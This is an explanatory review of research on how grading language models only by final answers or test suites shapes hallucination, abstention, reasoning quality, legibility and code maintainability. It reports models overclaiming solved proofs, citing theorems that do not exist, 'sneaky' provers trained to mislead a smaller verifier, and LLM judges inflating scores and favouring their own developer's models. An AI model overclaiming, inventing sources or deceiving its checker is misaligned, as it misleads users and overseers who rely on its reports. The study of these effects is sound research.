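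*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, tests part of this argument on four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). As a simple safeguard, each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, for example that abstaining earns 75% credit. Under those rules, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. The experiment shows that accuracy can make a useful safeguard look bad, but not how often developers have rejected one for that reason.

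Kalai and colleagues also argue that false answers begin in pretraining, before any grader is involved. Their proof uses a language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. This classifier often errs when no pattern separates true statements from false ones, as with birthdays. They show that a well-calibrated model must produce false statements at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

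A model that invents a birthday after training on an answer key may have done so before that training. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which RLHF and similar methods, applied later in training, reduced hallucinations such as common misconceptions. To show that the answer key caused the problem, a researcher has to test the same model before and after training on it.

### The hallucination tax

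Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made that comparison on four open models. Two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), and two had already been trained to follow instructions (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They trained each with PPO on 40,007 mathematics problems, mainly from competitions, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but that reply received 0, the same as a wrong answer.

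The researchers then gave the models questions that have no answer and counted how often the models replied "I don't know" in the required format. The questions were 600 math word problems that people had labelled unanswerable (UWMP), 1,032 unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware), and 246 competition problems that the team had altered and checked by hand (SUM).

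Refusal rates fell for all four models. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate went from 30% to 8%, and the paper reports that the steepest relative falls were more than 80%. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the trained model refused fewer than 10% of the questions. The models were already poor at refusing before training, with average refusal rates between 0 and 20%, and training on the answer key removed most of the ability they had.

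To repair the damage, Shi and colleagues put unanswerable problems into the training set. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems by deleting a key fact, making one ambiguous, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the question itself. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the rewrites and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable, although their agreement was only moderate. On these problems, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table shows results after standard training and after training with 10% of the set replaced by such problems.

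| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal rate, unanswerable questions* | | | | |
| UWMP (word problems) | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| SelfAware (factual) | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| SUM (competition problems) | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| *Accuracy, answerable questions* | | | | |
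| GSM8K (grade-school) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| OlympiadBench | 25% → 23% | 25% → 23% | 23% → 22% | 11% → 9% |
| Minerva (undergraduate) | 24% → 22% | 23% → 19% | 17% → 17% | 17% → 19% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

The three larger models learned to refuse most of the unanswerable questions, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed on the mathematical ones. Raising the share of unanswerable problems in its training to 30% increased its average refusal rate to about 90% while its accuracy held steady, but at 50% its accuracy fell.

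The repair also lowered accuracy in 14 of the 20 comparisons and raised it in one. Most of the drops were between 1 and 5 points. The largest were on AMC 2023, where there were only 40 problems, so a 10-point fall means four problems, averaged over eight runs. Refusals and wrong answers both count against accuracy, so some of the loss may come from solvable problems that the model declined, which many users would mind less than a confident error. Larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy more. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed around 50%.

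This is one of the better studies of outcome grading for evidence about cause, because it measures the same models before and after training. The ideal control would be a second copy of each model that differs only in the grade. The repaired models come close, but the repair changed a tenth of the questions as well as the rewards. "I don't know" earned nothing on solvable problems in either version, so the study cannot show whether abstention collapsed because the grade counted it as an error or because the original training set had no questions for which it was the right answer. Rewarding abstention on ordinary questions would separate the two explanations.

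Shi and colleagues' tests do not support their further claim that the repaired models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. They base this claim on SelfAware, where models trained only on mathematics still refused unanswerable factual questions. But all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would score 100% on SelfAware and lose nothing elsewhere in the table. A set of answerable factual questions could have ruled this out.

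### Abstention in newer models

Small open models trained on one dataset may differ from the products people use, and developers rarely describe in full how they train those products. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models from April 2025, as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than models without reasoning training.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini attempted almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's next small reasoning model, abstained often and made far fewer errors, with only slightly lower accuracy. Judged on accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, which is Kalai and colleagues' main complaint. The comparison also shows that a developer can restore a good deal of abstention in a reasoning model while giving up few correct answers. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show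 which change in training was responsible.

The four leading models in the 2026 study were still overconfident when they knew the rules. They abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. But in the versions equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being correct was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues ran the models on default settings and did not intend the test as a ranking.

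Models can also signal doubt in how they word an answer, but this signal is weak too. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models in its tests hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. Some of the test questions left out what they referred to. Of the 471 answers that models attempted to such questions, only 27 first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing context.

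The problem has therefore shrunk in at least one family of models but has not gone away. None of these newer results isolates the effect of training on answer keys, because the developers also used other methods and the tests compare finished models. Shi's experiment remains more direct evidence of the cause.

### Right answers from wrong steps

When a model does answer, checking the answer against a key doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on reasoning steps. The DeepMind study used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

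The outcome-based method began with a model that had five worked examples in its prompt. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right final answer, then repeated the cycle. Any flawed solution that reached the right answer also went into the training set. The main step-based method trained the model to imitate solutions that people had written.

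Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models to score each step of a solution. One learned from people's judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. The other learned from whether the solution reached the right final answer, so it needed only the answer key. They used these reward models to pick the best of 96 solutions at test time, to supply the training signal, or both. When they used neither reward model, they took the model's most common answer.

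For the audit measure, human raters checked the steps of 200 solutions per model, all with correct final answers. The measure is the share of these solutions with at least one faulty step. The brackets in the table give that share when both raters had to find a fault (the lower figure) and when one was enough (the higher).

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
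|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
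| Reward model trained on final answers | Same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human-written solutions, then reward model trained on final answers | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human-written solutions, then reward model trained on steps | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The paper's best-known result is in the first two rows. Training on final answers alone led to about as many wrong final answers as imitating human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but nearly one in five of the correct answers it produced relied on a faulty step. One such solution correctly concluded that a character uses 12 face masks every two days, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

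That gap does not show that outcome grading made the reasoning worse, because the outcome-trained model never studied human solutions, and Uesato and colleagues did not measure the reasoning of the prompted model it started from. The only before-and-after comparison without a reward model is between the second and third rows, where they added outcome training to a model that had already learned to imitate human solutions. Wrong final answers fell by 2.1 points, and reasoning was left roughly unharmed, since the rise in faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 12.1% is too small to distinguish from noise.

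More surprisingly, when the reward model that learned only from final answers judged individual steps, it agreed with people 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer and check against it. Training the prompted model on this reward model's scores, instead of directly on final answers, cut faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. Here the reward model's departures from its labels improved the grade, whereas in RLHF the reward model's errors favoured long answers to users' detriment.

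Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, sound steps and correct answers are complements in arithmetic, but they need not be in work where a bad process can produce a well-rated result, such as when a system manipulates users into reporting satisfaction. The study's training method also learned only by copying successes. PPO and GRPO also make failed outputs less likely and usually run for much longer, so they may cause larger changes than the small ones found in this study.

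Faulty steps may also have made it harder to tell when to withhold an answer. The researchers let each system abstain on the 30% of problems where the reward model had least confidence in the chosen solution. This cut the error rate on the remaining problems about fivefold for models trained on human solutions, in one case from 14.1% to 2.7%, but only about threefold for the model trained only on final answers. The researchers suggest that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the steps are sound, but say the effect needs more study.

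### Correct solutions that people cannot check

Sound reasoning can still be hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, with a grader that checked only the final answer. The trained model became highly accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

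To measure the loss, the researchers showed paid checkers solutions from the starting model and from two later points in training (3,000 and 7,000 steps), giving them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right. The checkers could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's work. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover verifier games improve legibility*, reports that the checkers made nearly twice as many errors.

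A long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds even if every line is clear, so part of the loss comes from length rather than obscurity. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a timed judgment of correctness is only one way to measure legibility. Still, a busy user faces much the same limit, and Wen and colleagues' control experiment found an effect in the same direction, with people approving somewhat more wrong answers after training that rewarded true correctness.

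Kirchner and colleagues then changed how solutions were graded. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the large model to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in a helpful role and for incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. After each round they retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, so that it became harder to fool.

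By the end of training, checkers judged the helpful model's solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and the model solved many more problems than it had at the start. But it solved fewer than the copy trained on correctness alone, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. The two versions began from the same kind of model and trained with the same algorithm, but only the one whose grade depended on readability stayed readable. This is strong evidence that the grade caused the other's decline. The method is sensitive to the verifier's size. A verifier as large as the solver led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions, and one only a ten-thousandth of the solver's size made training unstable.

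The tax may arise because the model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the two tasks, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* does this by training a solver for correctness alone, then training a separate "translator" model to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a weaker model can check.

### Olympiad proofs

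An answer key can check the final number in a word problem but not a proof, so an exam made up of proofs shows how far skill at final answers carries over to proof writing. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, testing the first models within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Four mathematicians with olympiad experience marked the solutions, two to a problem, with up to 7 points for each solution and 42 for the whole exam.

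DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version scored highest, with 12.6 out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. By then, leading models performed about as well as top human entrants on competitions that check only final answers, such as the AIME. The most common fault was bad logic, including dismissing a step as trivial when the proof depended on it. Models also checked a few small cases and then asserted the general claim, a shortcut that often works when only the final number is graded.

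Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. The notable exceptions were two attempts at the second problem, where o3 said it could not give a rigorous solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that do not seem to exist, mostly on problems it could not solve. This is consistent with what a right-or-wrong grade would encourage, but Petrov and colleagues attribute the invented citations to the model having learned to work with internet access, which it did not have here.

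One habit does seem to come from training on an answer key. Many models put a final answer in a marked box, as such training usually requires, although most of the olympiad problems asked for a proof. On the fifth problem, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that the condition holds for every even number, but then reasoned that it should give a single integer and boxed only 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training methods such as GRPO.

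The study did not test that explanation, and the low scores have other possible causes. Olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, and rigorous proofs may be harder to learn than correct numerical answers. Because the study compares finished models on two kinds of task, it can show that proof-writing lagged behind final answers, but not what training on answer keys contributed.

The lag was also shrinking quickly. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.0 and the May version scored 12.6. The May version made no critical calculation errors, which the original had made frequently. The gain may be partly because the problems were public before the May version came out, as they were before o3 and o4-mini came out. These scores are for models from the first half of 2025 and are weak evidence of what later models can prove.

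Clarity also varied between developers. The judges found solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro well organised even when they were wrong, while those from QwQ and Google's Flash-Thinking were often chaotic. Petrov and colleagues infer that OpenAI trained its models for coherence. If so, a model trained heavily on answers can still produce readable solutions, provided that something else in its training rewards readability.

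Grading proofs automatically would be the obvious remedy, but the models of that time were poor judges. Petrov and colleagues had three of them mark the same work, using the marking scheme and a correct solution. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini gave points for unjustified steps and inflated scores by up to 22 times. The third, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks overall but favoured solutions written by OpenAI's models.

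## Test suites as the grade: code that passes but is hard to maintain

A computer can check a program by running it on a suite of tests, whereas a proof needs an expert to mark it. For a function that finds the median of a list, one test might run it on 3, 1 and 2 and check that it returns 2. A function that sorts the list and returns the middle item passes. A function that gives the wrong answer for every list with an even number of items also passes, unless some test uses such a list.

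When developers use tests as the training grade, a common reward is 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 if it doesn't. Running a program can't show whether its names make sense, or whether the same 20 lines appear in five places, where any bug in them would have to be fixed five times. A change that repairs one bug and needlessly rewrites three other files will also pass if those files still work.

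Tests could catch some other faults, but often nobody has written those tests. For example, a web page that pastes whatever a visitor types into a database query returns the right records for ordinary names, but an attacker can type a command that exposes the whole table. A model that writes such a page is not reward hacking, because it has not tampered with the tests.

### What maintainers would accept

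Maintainers, who look after open-source projects, judge many of these qualities when they review each proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the project's code. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how often maintainers would accept AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI pull requests. The pull requests were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. An automated grader checks each attempt by running the project's own tests. The maintainers' three projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. Five models wrote the pull requests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For each one, the maintainers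 either accepted the change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how much progress the patch made towards something they could merge.

The maintainers were not told who had written each patch. The AI patches were mixed with 47 that people had written and the projects had merged. METR concedes that the blinding was imperfect, because AI code often has a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember an old patch.

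The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had previously been merged. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. On this scale, the automated grader rated the models 24.2 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers did, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

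Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers' inconsistent standards affect human and AI patches equally. If maintainers approved some human patches because they recognised them, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap too wide. METR also tried a more lenient measure, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of human patches met this threshold, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. So minor objections to nearly finished patches do not account for the gap.

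Many of the rejections were for functional faults, not style. Maintainers could reject a patch because it did not fix the issue or had bugs, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor, for example if it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more test-passing patches that did not do what they were supposed to. The acceptance rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many test failures were replaced by patches whose main fault was poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

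A better test suite would prevent some of the rejections by catching bugs that the existing tests miss, but no number of tests will catch a confusing design. Part of the 24-point gap therefore exists because the tests don't properly measure correctness, the one quality they are meant to measure.

METR does not claim that the models could do no better. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Unlike in normal review, maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI patches, but they could not run the project's automatic checks and had to find bugs by reading.

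The study's evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may do better or worse.

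### Code that has to grow

The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. A clumsy patch of that size does little harm by itself, but poor structure makes code harder to build on later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed around that later difficulty. It has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, an AI agent receives a new specification and has to extend the code it wrote earlier, without any record of its previous conversation.

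In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. It starts with exact text and simple patterns in Python files, then adds, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, matching on code structure, automatic fixes, and support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that hard-codes Python throughout the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design. It never sees the tests.

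Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of damage. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity has piled up in a few overgrown functions. Each function has a cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate routes through it, which rises with every branch. Its mass is that complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines:

mass = complexity × √lines

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and two 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200 and each small one has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.8. Splitting the large function into four pieces like the small ones would reduce erosion to zero.

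Verbosity is the share of lines that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other lines in the program. If 50 lines of a 200-line program match a pattern and 40 are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, verbosity is 80/200, or 0.4.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

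Orlanski and colleagues applied the same two measures to 473 open-source Python projects, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. The table compares the average for the projects' latest versions with several models' results. "Core tests" cover only the behaviour that a checkpoint's specification states or shows, and leave out the earlier stages.

| | Checkpoints with every test passed | Checkpoints with core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
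|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt against bad habits | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt to plan first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4, prompt against bad habits | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain prompt | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, prompt against bad habits | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
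| Claude Opus 4.7, plain prompt | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 473 human projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Across all the models, erosion averaged 0.68 and verbosity 0.44, about twice the human figures. Human code also got worse with time, but more slowly. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects with enough history to measure, close to the 75.5% of agent runs, but the typical rise per step was about a seventh of the agents'. The typical rise in erosion was a fifth of the agents'.

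The levels in this comparison are more trustworthy than the rates, because a step for an agent is a whole new feature, while a step for a human project is the interval between two sampled versions, which could contain one small fix or months of work. Also, no person attempted the 36 problems, and a mature project with many reviewers differs from a program that one agent writes from scratch. The measures also count some deliberate choices as faults. The popular transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, as high as a typical agent's, because it keeps a separate file for each family of models and repeats code between them.

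GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the core tests about equally often (66.8% and 65.8%), yet Opus 4.7's code was far more eroded and about 1.5 times as verbose. Models can therefore do similarly well on tests while writing very different code. This result is a poor basis for generalising about OpenAI and Anthropic, because the maintainers in METR's study preferred the quality of Anthropic's code to that of GPT-5's. The two studies tested different models and defined quality differently.

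Asking for better code reduced the problem. One prompt told the agent to avoid bad habits such as oversized functions, needless safety checks, trivial wrappers and deep nesting. On GPT-5.5 it cut erosion by more than half and verbosity by about a third. The other prompt, which asked for a plan before any code and warned against many of the same habits, had a smaller effect. So these models could write much cleaner code than they did by default, although a prompt that forbids oversized functions can be expected to improve a measure of them.

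Neither prompt did much to stop the decline in quality, which still averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the prompt against bad habits ended with cleaner code than it started with. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average and usually reduced the share of checkpoints where every test passed. On GPT-5.5 that share fell by 5.6 points, or 11 of 196 checkpoints. This looks like the trade-off that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts when two qualities compete for effort, but Orlanski and colleagues report only one run for each combination, and on GPT-5.3 Codex the prompt against bad habits did not lower this share.

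Erosion may not be a good measure of maintainability. If it were, agents should find more eroded code harder to extend. In a check by Orlanski and colleagues, erosion had almost no correlation with passing the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines predicted cost much better (0.50). Eroded code may still be hard for people to work with, but the benchmark did not test that.

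Later models have improved on verbosity more clearly than on erosion. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, run by a company that helps to fund the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a verbosity of 0.16 at extra-high effort, below the human average, but its erosion of 0.56 is worse than GPT-5.5's. More effort seems to help. Between medium and extra-high effort, the erosion of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 0.70 to 0.50 and its verbosity from 0.35 to 0.24, while its cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17. In Wang and Huang's model, a larger budget likewise raises the quality that the grade does not measure. The leaderboard's results are only roughly comparable, because Snorkel AI does not label the prompts, and at least one of its results for GPT-5.4 matches the run with the prompt against bad habits.

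### Other qualities as models improve

Programmers also care about speed and security, which neither study measured. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026), a single-author preprint, covers both along with maintainability. It combines a review of 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code with new experiments.

Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality beyond the neglected one they were trying to improve. Most therefore could not show whether, for example, a technique that made code more secure also made it slower or harder to read. For nearly three in ten of the techniques that improved their target quality, the researchers did not report the effect on correctness.

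For the new experiments, Kadam ran thirteen current models on benchmarks for each quality. Maintainability and security improved with the models' general ability, but efficiency did not. The table gives the results for the four models he studied most closely, each with a single attempt and no special instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 is by far the best of the four at programming, as the first row shows.

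| | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent contest problems solved | 69.8% | 21.9% | 27.7% | 23.0% |
| Maintainability problems per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Speed score relative to expert human solutions (higher is better) | 47.8% | 61.3% | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| Web back ends both correct and secure | 58.5% | 26.4% | 33.0% | 30.2% |
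| Programs with at least one security problem | 42.7% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 48.7% |

Opus 5.5 had the fewest maintainability problems and the worst speed score. Its results in the two security rows differ. It wrote about twice as many back ends that were both correct and secure, but that measure rises whenever correctness rises. On a different benchmark, an automatic scanner found a security problem in about as many of its programs as in the weaker models'. The apparent gain in security may come partly from the programs working more often, although scanners also miss flaws and raise false alarms. Leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real projects.

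A quality can improve with a model's ability and still lag behind its test scores, and these results suggest that the size of the lag depends on the quality. Clean structure may help a model get difficult programs right, whereas a slow program passes as easily as a fast one unless a test has a strict time limit. Kadam did not test whether this explains the difference in lag, and developers may also have trained their stronger models to write readable code.

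Instructions helped less in these experiments than on the SlopCodeBench problems. Asking for maintainable code in a single attempt increased maintainability problems by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines on all four models, and the programs were longer. The tasks were mostly short and self-contained, so a model had less structure to get wrong than one that extends its own program eight times. The prompts were also worded differently.

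Kadam's results need independent confirmation. He used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to screen the studies and extract their results, and reviewed its decisions himself. A second person checked a sample without seeing the model's answers and agreed with it on the direction of an effect 79% of the time. Kadam left out 687 of the 1,777 reports he sought because he could not obtain their full text. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models tested and one of the readability judges, though an OpenAI model and two human raters broadly agreed with its scores.

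### Grading the whole change

In 2026, benchmarks started to score some of the qualities that tests leave out. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released one called FrontierCode in June. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that the maintainers of 36 open-source projects built from their own repositories, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

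Each task has a list of criteria, and the maintainer marks some as blockers, which a solution must meet before it could be merged. Hidden tests check the code's behaviour. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change, and a language model reviews the code for readability and for the project's conventions. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the fault. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

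One task requires a helper function that prints warnings, and every warning in the program must use it. On warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The program's output is the same either way, so a test of that output would not detect the problem. But if someone later changed the helper to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

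At launch, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Cognition later revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the main set in version 1.1 holds the 100 hardest tasks, and a run scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a third-party copy of Cognition's results, listed Claude Opus 5.5 first of 18 models in October 2026, with 54.6 out of 100. The lowest score was 31.8. The rise from 13.4 to 54.6 is not evidence of progress, because the two figures come from different task sets and benchmark versions. Cognition has since moved on to version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists separately.

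Even in the newest of these results, the strongest model lost nearly half of the available score. It is unclear how much it lost for poor quality alone, because a bug and a badly placed line of output can each reduce a solution's score to zero. Outsiders also have to trust Cognition's choice of blockers, because the company keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, and it sells a coding agent itself.

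### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, whose creators extracted its 731 public tasks automatically from the histories of software projects. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and five experienced engineers examined each one. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

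Common faults include tests that insist on details the task never mentions, so correct programs fail, and tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete programs pass. The engineers chose insufficient checking as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. OpenAI says some tests are too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

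METR found much less of this in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random, and people had already screened the benchmark for unfair tests. But Kadam cites an OpenAI audit of the same benchmark, which found that at least 59.4% of the tasks examined had tests that reject correct solutions. The results may differ because OpenAI examined tasks that models often failed, and an unfair test makes a task harder to pass.

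Tests that check too little have inflated scores for years. When Liu and colleagues gave HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

These are faults in benchmarks, but they would matter more in training. If a test requires the names one programmer chose, a sound alternative gets the same reward as a broken program. Training would then discourage the alternative, just as marking "I don't know" as an error discourages abstention. Developers rarely publish the tests they train on, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

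### Whether training on tests is the cause

There is good evidence that AI-written code that passes its tests often falls short in other ways, but much weaker evidence that grading by tests causes these shortcomings. METR and Lu and colleagues both judged code from finished models against maintainers' standards. Orlanski and colleagues compared such code with human projects, and Kadam compared models with one another. None of these studies measured the quality of one model's code before and after training graded only by tests.

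Several other causes could produce the same shortfall. Models first learn to program by predicting public code, some of which is repetitive and insecure. In an early study that Kadam cites, Pearce and colleagues prompted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with situations that invite well-known security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Copilot's model had learned mainly by imitating code on GitHub, so test-graded training isn't needed to explain insecure code. Such training might still have made the problem worse or failed to reduce it.

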